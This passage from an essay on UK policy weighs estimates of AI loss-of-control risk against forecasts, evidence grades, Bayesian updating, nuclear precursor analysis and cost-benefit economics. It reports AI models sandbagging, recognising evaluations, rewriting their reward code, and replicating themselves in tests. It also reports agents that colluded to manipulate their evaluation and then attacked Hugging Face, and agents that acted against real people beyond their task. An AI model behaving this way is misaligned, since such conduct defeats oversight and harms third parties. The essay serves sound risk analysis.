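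None of the rows gives the probability of loss of control. The Delphi experts most often named weapons and cyberattacks among their top concerns, and people can use AI for both without losing control of it. The harm event with a 62 percent chance could be an AI-caused error in a power grid that engineers fix the same week.

The forecasts in the table also depend on what governments do. Some of the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe on that scale was less likely because earlier, smaller disasters would push governments to adopt protective rules. If a minister used these panelists' low estimate as a reason not to make rules, the estimate would no longer apply. For asteroids, risk assessors can avoid this problem by calculating the chance of a collision if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. For AI, that baseline is hard to define because companies already work on making their systems controllable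 so they can sell them.

### Verdicts in words

Parliament came closest to giving an official estimate with a time frame. In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The committee judged it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within the next decade.

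The committee's estimate is much more useful than Sunak's "unlikely" because its dates allow for a risk that grows. But its wording raises the same difficulty as "highly unlikely" did in Annex A. Under the yardstick, it allows a chance of up to 5 percent within three years (by February 2027) and of 10 to 20 percent within ten (by 2034), even though the committee thought people were exaggerating the existential danger.

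The *International AI Safety Report* addresses loss of control specifically but gives no probability for it. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe. Only the last group's view resembled Sunak's. The 2026 edition's phrase "uncertain likelihood" is consistent with all three views.

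More recently, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, September 2026). His remark is about loss of control specifically and gives a rough timeframe, but "meaningful" could mean 1 percent or 30 percent, since someone who thought a 1 percent risk intolerable would use the word for either.

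### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should stop using such probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

Forecasters can estimate how likely an event is by counting similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Extinction from AI has no reference class. People have tried using the extinction of animal species or the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows whether engineers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

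Failing that, a forecaster can calculate the probability from a theory that has proved reliable. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates them to large ones. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

People have built models anyway. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a Future Fund competition, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, which is closer to loss of control than the events in the survey questions are. His main point, though, was that a single average is misleading when the probabilities behind it are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Suppose nine of ten equally credible models put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and the tenth puts it at 1 in 2. The average is about 5 percent, which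 none of the ten models supports. The result is only as reliable as the inputs, which for AI are largely guesses.

The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. People reasonably trust a weather forecaster who can't explain every step but has been right for years. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build such a record on extinction, and that a record on ordinary events would not reveal a habit of exaggerating the probability of rare ones.

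They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. The first always gives an event's true probability. The second does the same unless it is below 1 percent, in which case she says 1 percent, even if the truth is 1 in a million. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Only about one event in a hundred falls in the range where the second forecaster is wrong, and her penalty there is tiny because such events hardly ever happen. To be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scored better, someone would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under a common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

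The numbers are so large partly because of how the test is set up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally. If every event in those questions also had a true probability below 1 percent, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand questions would be enough under the first method. Somebody could run that test, but it would measure skill at judging familiar kinds of rare events, such as bank failures or coups, and Narayanan and Kapoor would still ask why that skill should carry over to AI.

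They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to forecast it. In a footnote, they accept that the estimates might also be too low for other reasons, but they set those reasons aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the figure behind the restriction. That principle assigns the burden of proof but doesn't show that the true probability is low.

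### Replies

One of the essay's readers asked whether uncertainty also undermines low estimates. If nobody can justify 10 percent, nobody can justify 0.01 percent or a minister's "unlikely" either. Narayanan and Kapoor were criticizing people who use high estimates to argue for restricting AI, but their reasoning applies equally to officials who use low estimates to argue for waiting. It weakens Sunak's premise that the risk is unlikely more than his conclusion, since Kyle later argued for attention to the risk without calling it unlikely.

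They still want governments to act, through policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and are worth having even if the risk is negligible. The same reader pointed out that such policies should also work if the risk is high, which is a more demanding condition. Better incident reporting easily meets the first condition, but it is much less clear that it meets the second.

Another reply is that policymakers can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. A government that spends £100 million on AI safety and nothing on defence against aliens has made a judgement about likelihood, whether or not anyone wrote it down. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that explicit forecasts let people see who keeps getting AI progress right and hold forecasters to account. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones,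 such as an AI system's score on a test. The disagreement is over whether forecasters who are right about milestones are also more likely to be right about extinction, and the aftermath of the 2022 tournament gives little support to the view that they are.

A researcher commenting on the newsletter of Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, suggested that a government could avoid part of the dispute by first deciding how high the risk must be to justify a particular measure, then asking whether the risk exceeds that level. If a testing programme is justified at any probability over 1 in 10,000, it doesn't matter whether the experts' 3 percent or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is nearer the truth. If a pause in development is justified only above 1 percent, the decision depends on which estimate is nearer the truth. The estimates may therefore be good enough for deciding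 on modest measures but useless for deciding on drastic ones. This approach still assumes that the true probability lies somewhere near the published range, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

### Grading the evidence instead

It is also possible to leave the probability alone and ask how good the evidence is. This is what Uuk and colleagues did with the 19 experimental studies behind their verdict of "weakly plausible". They looked for eight properties that an AI system would need, according to the literature, to escape control while seeking power:

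- **Agency**: acting, planning and using tools on its own.
- **Autonomous replication**: making copies of itself and keeping them running.
- **Goal misgeneralisation**: learning the wrong goal in training, as the coin-collecting agent did.
- **Persuasion**: changing people's minds.
- **Reward hacking**: exploiting flaws in the feedback that trains it.
- **Self-preservation**: resisting shutdown.
- **Situational awareness**: knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in.
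- **Strategic deception**: creating false beliefs to get what it is after.

Some studies covered more than one property, which made 25 study–property pairs. Three authors independently scored each pair on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A model that recognises a well-known test may be detecting that it is being tested, or it may have memorised the test. *Content validity* is whether the test covers the whole property. For example, a test of copying files to another computer covers only part of surviving there. *External validity* is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

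If a study failed badly on any of the three, its evidence was graded "speculative", whichever way it pointed. Studies that mostly needed to be read with caution were graded "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on their findings. Those that were sound in most respects could be graded "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. Situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. Models failed the tests for it in the strongest study of the set, which was the only one to earn a "highly" in either direction. More generous scoring could change the rating for situational awareness to "weakly plausible".

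The evidence on reward hacking illustrates the weakness that the grades describe. In one experiment, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. A few of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did this less than 1 percent of the time, but further training did not fully stop it. That figure is a rate in an artificial setting, not the probability of losing control. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a system used for a million tasks a day would make a thousand attempts daily, though most of them might be harmless.

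The overall verdict is not a probability either. Uuk and colleagues did not combine the eight grades, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together or knows whether having all of them would be enough. If eight necessary conditions each had an independent 1 in 2 chance, the chance of all eight holding would be 1 in 256, but eight grades of "weakly plausible" cannot be multiplied in this way. In this respect, the grades are more like PHIA's confidence ratings than the bands of its yardstick.

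A grade can also change when the danger does not. If someone repeated a weak experiment with a better design and got the same result, the grade might rise to "highly plausible" even though the AI systems had not changed. The danger can also change without affecting the grade, because the search for studies ended in August 2025. The systems assessed were already a generation old at publication, and the grades don't reflect the incidents of 2026.

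The selection of studies is also biased towards evidence of danger, because the authors favoured influential papers, and striking demonstrations of dangerous behaviour attract more attention than experiments that find nothing. Even so, they rated no property higher than "weakly plausible", so their verdict is more cautious than it first appears.

More experiments might not settle the matter. None of the 19 studies scored well on external validity, and perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties could do so responsibly. To find out for certain whether an AI system would escape onto the internet and keep itself running there, researchers would have to give it a real chance to do so. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn regulators not to demand the same standard of proof for loss of control as for simpler risks, since the evidence could stay weak even if the danger were high.

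## How incidents and test results change the estimate

A severe loss of control has never happened, so evidence about its likelihood has to come from lesser events, such as a rising test score or an AI agent breaking into a computer. How much such an event should change the estimate depends on how likely the event would be if the danger were real, compared with if it weren't.

Bayes' rule, a theorem from the eighteenth century, turns that comparison into a number. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a severe loss of control within twenty years, which is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Then an incident occurs that is five times likelier if the danger is real. The official multiplies the odds by five:

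new odds = old odds × 5 = 5 : 99

Odds of 5 to 99 are a probability of 5 ÷ 104, or about 4.8 percent.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible futures end in disaster, and that the incident happens in half of those 100 and in a tenth of the other 9,900. That makes 50 futures with both the incident and the disaster, and 990 with the incident alone. Someone who has just seen the incident is in one of these 1,040 futures, so the chance of disaster is 50 out of 1,040, which is again 4.8 percent. The estimate has nearly quintupled from 1 percent, but most futures with such an incident still do not end in disaster.

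| Estimate before | After evidence twice as likely if the danger is real | Five times as likely | Twenty times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 2% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |

Two people can agree completely about what an incident shows and still be far apart afterwards, because they started far apart.

The weak point is the "five times". Nobody can look it up, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to it just as they object to the 1 percent. The rule still helps expose mistakes. One is asking how well an incident fits the danger without asking how well it fits the alternative. Another is counting the same evidence repeatedly. Three independent pieces of evidence, each five times likelier if the danger is real, would raise the estimate from 1 percent to 56 percent. If all three merely reflect newer models writing better code, the right estimate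 may be little more than 4.8 percent.

### Near misses in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem. Reactor cores hardly ever melt, so a count of meltdowns gives a poor estimate of how often to expect one. Engineers also study near misses and estimate how close each came to an accident. This is called precursor analysis, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a programme for it since 1979.

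The engineers begin with the sequences of failures that could damage a core, and estimate how often each valve, pump and operator action in a sequence fails. When one of these fails at a real plant, they set its probability of failure to 1, leave the others unchanged, and recalculate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a core melts only if a valve fails (1 in 100), a backup pump fails (1 in 50) and the operators respond too late (1 in 20). If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 100,000. If the valve sticks, the chance of a meltdown rises to 1 in 1,000, and if the pump fails too, it rises to 1 in 20. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if the chance that it would lead to a meltdown is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if that chance is at least 1 in 1,000. Ten events a year at 1 in 1,000 would suggest roughly one meltdown a century.

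In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators worked out what had happened and stopped the leak after about twenty minutes, with no damage to the core. In March 1979 a valve with the same function stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. On its own, the Davis-Besse event could be mistaken for a maintenance problem.

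The method needs a list of the barriers between normal operation and disaster, and a failure rate for each. For AI, people can list some of the barriers but know hardly any of their failure rates.

### What AISI's tests add

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two years of tests on more than 30 advanced models. Its chapter on loss of control argues, as Sunak did, that the outcome is severe enough to warrant close attention, but calls it uncertain rather than unlikely.

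AISI used 11 simplified tasks to measure how well models could copy themselves across the internet. The tasks included buying time on cloud computers and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The models were best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new hardware and keep access to it. AISI thought the models would probably fail in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself without being prompted.

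A jump in scores from 5 to 60 percent may not be strong evidence of danger to someone who already expected AI to improve. An AI system that escapes its operators probably needs the skills being tested, so suppose there was a 95 percent chance of seeing the jump if the danger is real. Companies also want their models to have these skills for ordinary software work, so suppose there was a 70 percent chance of seeing it anyway. The official's estimate should then rise from 1 percent to just under 1.4 percent. If scores had stayed below 5 percent, the estimate should have fallen to about 0.2 percent, because the AI would have lacked skills it probably needs to escape.

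AISI also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Its automated monitor found no model reasoning about doing this in more than 2,700 transcripts. Even if the monitor caught every case and the transcripts were independent, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 900. AISI acknowledged that the monitor could also miss sandbagging that left no trace in a model's written reasoning. In a few transcripts, models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently.

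Good behaviour in tests has become much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because models more often recognise that they are being tested. Misbehaviour is still as alarming as before. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the test in 85 percent of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise it. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in half the runs that it does not recognise as tests, and never in the others, while a safe model always behaves. If the dangerous model never recognised a test, ten clean runs would reduce the odds that a model was dangerous by a factor of about 1,000. If it recognised 85 percent of them, the same result would reduce the odds by a factor of only about two.

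Other findings have gone out of date. In the Trends Report, models still struggled with simulated network attacks that required success at several stages in a row. A year later, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models took over a much better defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model failed every time.

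That is a large gain in capability, and it makes one barrier look weaker. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network during the test. A severe loss of control would require an AI system to keep going while people fought back. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

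### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. In another incident that year, AI agents entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation.

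The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of the institute's own test runs, agents used internet access to take sustained action against real people, which went beyond their assigned task. The paper describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector.

These can be read as precursors. At Hugging Face, the separation between the agents, the boundary around the evaluation and OpenAI's monitoring all failed. Two barriers held, the victim's ability to notice the attack and people's ability to stop the agents once they knew. An engineer would set the probability of the first three failures to 1 and estimate how likely the other two barriers were to fail. If they fail independently, each 1 time in 10, the incident had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming something much worse. If each fails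 1 time in 1,000, the chance was 1 in a million, the minimum for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to call an event a precursor. Nobody has the records needed to choose between these figures.

The other reading is that these were contained security failures, which provide little evidence about the extreme case. The agents were taking a cyber test, so they had been assigned to break into computers, and they did it in the wrong place. Manipulating an evaluation is cheating, which a system can do without any tendency to resist people permanently. If ordinary precautions are enough, the incidents mostly show that those precautions were missing. AISI's response fits this reading. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

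The two readings are more compatible than they seem. The stuck valve of 1977 was an equipment fault that the operators contained, and it was also a precursor. How much an incident should change the estimate depends on which barriers were left and whether they would hold against a more capable system. The official might reasonably raise the 1 percent estimate to 2 percent on the security reading or 4.8 percent on the precursor reading, though neither figure settles much by itself.

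The incidents are much stronger evidence about a bounded loss of control than about the strict kind. Hundreds of agents attacking a real company, unnoticed by their developer, is fairly similar to hundreds of agents disrupting a port. Human extinction is a much more distant outcome, because it would require many further failures that nobody has observed. A government could therefore raise its estimate for the bounded kind considerably while barely changing its estimate for the strict kind.

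The number of incidents also depends on how many agents are running. If companies run ten times as many agents as a year earlier and incidents also rise tenfold, the rate per agent has not changed. The total danger would still have grown, but because more agents are running, and a better test environment might not be the right remedy. Nuclear regulators can divide incidents by years of reactor operation, but nobody publishes an equivalent figure for AI agents.

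After the Hugging Face attack, a letter published by the UK Parliament asked the government how it assessed the attack's implications for AI safety, whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. The reporting rules matter most for the estimate, because without them officials learn only of incidents that companies choose to disclose or that victims discover.

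### AISI's letter of 29 November 2026

The British government's wording changed later than the evidence did, and in September its position was still one that any minister could have given in 2023. When the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the subject in Parliament that month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also be a source of solutions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

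Two months later, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) gave him a stronger statement to quote. In it, AISI's directors set out their concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, says the directors believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could gain capabilities faster than people learn to supervise and control it if development stays on "the current course". They add that this could have significant consequences for harm.

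The directors' argument starts from how much AI companies already use AI in their own research. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, Anthropic's models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 percent of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six working days' worth of work by AI agents each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. The directors think progress could accelerate considerably as early as 2027.

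Control can weaken without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems miss can carry over into the next generation of models. ai-monitor reports a result from AISI that makes this reliance on AI checkers worrying. When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19 percent of known rule violations. When it could also read the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51 percent, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations look justified.

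This warning is at least partly about passive loss of control, so the studies that Uuk and colleagues graded have little bearing on it.

The letter also contains reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures come from the companies' internal estimates. The company figures and AISI's test scores both rise when models get better at programming, so they should not all count as separate reasons to raise the estimate.

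The directors wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. This lack of evidence rules out confidence that the techniques will work, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

The directors' wording differs from Sunak's "unlikely" in several ways. They tied the risk to "the current course", so their claim is about what could happen if companies and governments carry on as they are. They named a mechanism that people can watch develop. They also described a less extreme event than Sunak, who spoke of losing control completely. Capabilities could outrun oversight for a year without anything irreversible happening. A less extreme event is more likely, so some of the apparent rise in alarm since 2023 may come from this change of subject.

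The directors still gave no probability in that sentence. "Could" is compatible with a chance of 2 percent or 60 percent, and it does not appear on the Probability Yardstick. "Highly uncertain" resembles the confidence ratings that intelligence analysts attach to their estimates, but here there is no estimate to attach it to. The claim is also hard to prove wrong, because if nothing bad happens, the directors could fairly reply that the course changed or that they only said "could".

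### What ministers made of it

On 30 November, Burnham quoted the sentence to the Liaison Committee of House of Commons committee chairs and kept the words about uncertainty. He used firmer language of his own in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, where he says that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The directors had written only that capabilities could get ahead of control, while a tipping point suggests a threshold after which there is no easy way back. Like Sunak, Burnham said he did not want to be alarmist.

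He also told the committee that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. The attack was still under investigation. It is a good reason to improve cyber defences, but it is weak evidence about loss of control, because criminals can carry out such attacks with AI tools that obey them. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely whether or not the danger is real should not change the estimate.

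Burnham's main proposal is a "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. It would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
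- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Quick reporting and independent checks would also improve the estimate by supplying some of the failure rates needed for precursor analysis. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and AISI's directors think that AI progress could speed up sharply before then. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long. AISI plans to publish draft standards much sooner, but they will be voluntary, and the American government has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

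Other officials soon used similar language. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026) reports that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called recursive self-improvement imminent and said mechanisms were needed to stop AI's capabilities from exceeding people's ability to supervise or direct it. She also wanted independent evaluators to see new versions of models before release.

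Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, went furthest. When the Trends Report came out, he praised it for relying on "evidence, not speculation" in the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In December 2026, Times Radio asked him about an expert who said the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* reports that he replied, "I'm incredibly worried about it." He then said the most chronic risk was that Britain would depend on technology built by companies elsewhere.

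His answer concerned extinction, which AISI's central sentence does not mention, and he gave no probability for it.

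## Weighing severity against probability

Even a minister who is "incredibly worried" about human extinction has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and what to give up to do so. Governments routinely make similar decisions on a smaller scale. Transport officials put a price on the deaths that a safer junction would prevent, and safety inspectors apply a limit to the risk of death that a chemical plant may pose to people nearby. Anyone can apply these methods to loss of control over AI, but the answers differ enormously. Economists also disagree about whether the calculations are still valid when the worst outcome is human extinction.

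### Putting a price on a small reduction in risk

Cost-benefit analysis compares what a measure would achieve with what it would cost:

net value = reduction in probability × deaths avoided × value of preventing a death − cost

The deaths avoided are all those that the disaster would cause. The value of preventing a death comes from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, such as by buying smoke alarms, or from the extra wages they get for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's value for 2021 as $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

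Suppose a measure costs $50 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. The United States has about 330 million people, so the measure prevents 33,000 American deaths on average. At $11.8 million per death, preventing them is worth $389 billion, or $339 billion after subtracting the cost. Even at the lowest official value per death, the benefit exceeds the cost by $181 billion.

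The weak point is the assumption that the measure cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. If it cuts the chance by only 1 in a million, its benefit is $3.9 billion and the country has wasted about $46 billion. The measure breaks even at a reduction of about 1 in 78,000. Officials can count the crashes before and after they rebuild a road junction, but they could never tell from any record whether a safety programme had cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

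A cheap measure needs a much smaller effect to justify its cost. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a value of about £1.65 million per death for 2008 in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for its inspectors of major chemical sites. With that value and a British population of 69 million, the £100 million that Sunak's government put into its AI taskforce would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1.1 million. Nobody knows whether the taskforce met that target, though it seems an easy one, and a testing programme that gave ministers false confidence could increase the risk.

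The price per death is also unreliable when the risk is large. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. At $11.8 million each, the lives of all Americans would be worth $3.9 quadrillion, nearly 140 times what the country produces in a year. The method therefore works only for small changes in probability, though the disaster itself can be total.

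The American judge Richard Posner had tried a similar calculation for a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of such fears, Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, using a price of $50,000 per life. He admitted that the collider's benefits were hard or impossible to determine, so he chose an arbitrary figure of $250 million a year. The result was a net loss of $100 million, and he suggested that the experiment might not be worth running. The article rightly calls this analysis fragile, since using the Department of Transportation's value per death would have made Posner's cost of extinction 236 times as high. However, Posner thought he had exaggerated the benefits, and he wanted to show that the collider looked wasteful even so.

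### How much spending the ordinary rules would justify

Shulman and Thornley think that the rules governments already use could justify far more spending on preventing catastrophes. Their argument is based only on deaths in the near future, not on the people who would never be born if humanity died out.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Drawing on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk over the next century at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent a decade if it is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

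Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They then choose assumptions that count against their case. They use the lowest official value per death, $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays everything now and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7 percent a year. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About four-fifths of it would go to Americans already alive.

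On these cautious assumptions, the package's benefits match its costs if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 1,600. Shulman and Thornley defend their higher figure by asking the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but the figure is based on their judgement rather than on measurement.

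The package allows up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, a very small share of the total, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The case for the pandemic spending doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster, because pandemics about as bad as Covid-19 come roughly once a century and cost enormous sums. There is no comparable record to support the AI measures. To pay for itself on the same assumptions, the $10 billion would have to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

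The economist Charles Jones asked a different question, which was how far spending should rise before another dollar stops being worth it. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the rough answer comes from a short formula:

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks this is at least 0.01. He takes 1 percent as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. He values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times what an American consumes in a year. The product, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, is 0.018, so a country should spend at least about 1.8 percent of its income on reducing the risk.

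His full model gives much higher figures. Its main version has a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone after ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of national income |
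|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

For the United States, 15.8 percent is about $4.4 trillion a year, more than a hundred times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He admits that the comparison has limits and that nobody showed that 4 percent was the right amount. The risk he considers also includes people using AI to make a virus, so not all of the money would go towards preventing loss of control.

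Jones then ran the model ten million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of national income, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. If the 1 percent risk in the main version were 0.1 percent, for example, the best amount would be zero.

How much spending is justified therefore depends heavily on which probability is used. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100 is about 0.05 percent per decade if spread evenly, which would justify no spending in the main version of Jones's model. The AI experts' 3 percent is about 0.4 percent per decade, which would justify spending several percent of national income. Cheap measures may still be worthwhile on the lower estimate. Jones assumed that even the first dollars do little, since a whole year's income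 removes only half of the risk that money can remove. Shulman and Thornley think governments have spent so little that unusually effective measures are still available. A few good tests might achieve more per dollar than anything in Jones's model.

Jones said in a January 2026 interview about this work that he couldn't give the exact right number (Gilson, 2026). His estimate supports the claim that the right amount could be large more strongly than it supports the specific figure of 15.8 percent.

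### When AI's benefits count as a cost

Money spent on tests and research is easy to count. A pause in AI development would also delay the medicines and income that AI might bring, a loss that is harder to see. When that loss is included, the same economic reasoning can favour taking the risk.

In a slide presentation, Jones (2025) considered an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. If people benefit equally from each doubling of their income, however rich they are, they should accept a risk of up to 33 percent. If each doubling benefits them less as they get richer, the acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even these more cautious people should accept about 25 percent, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

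These figures are hard to take as advice because they rest on the assumptions that everyone dying at once is no worse than the same number of separate deaths, and that the benefits depend on taking the risk. A government that could get most of the cures a few years later, with a much smaller risk, would have no reason to accept a 25 percent risk.

The comparison has also favoured continuing research despite the risk of a biological catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of research against the chance that it helps someone cause such a catastrophe. The benefits and the danger balance if the danger is equivalent to a disaster that kills half of humanity once every 320 years. That is about four times the danger implied by the experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament and 77 times that implied by the superforecasters', so research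 remains worthwhile on either forecast.

For AI, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reached a far more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Assuming that nobody could halt AI development, they calculated that people should give up at least 10 percent of all consumption every year, forever, to remove even a risk of about 1 percent. Under some assumptions about how people value consumption, the share rose to almost all of it.

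### Fat tails

If the answer is "almost everything", the worst outcome probably dominates the calculation. The economist Martin Weitzman studied how this can happen, using climate change as his example, and called his result the "dismal theorem".

The expected loss from a danger is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the possible losses are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on without limit, and the loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 100, so it adds 0.1 to the expected loss. If each further loss is a hundred times less likely than the one before, the next two add 0.01 and 0.001, and the total never exceeds about 0.11. If each is only ten times less likely, the losses grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. Each one then adds another 0.1, and the expected loss has no finite value.

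A distribution has a *fat tail* when probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ignorance makes the tail fatter. People learn probabilities from experience, which includes few or no extreme events, so they can't rule out that such events are much more likely than they seem. An average over the possibilities has to include those in which extreme events are more likely.

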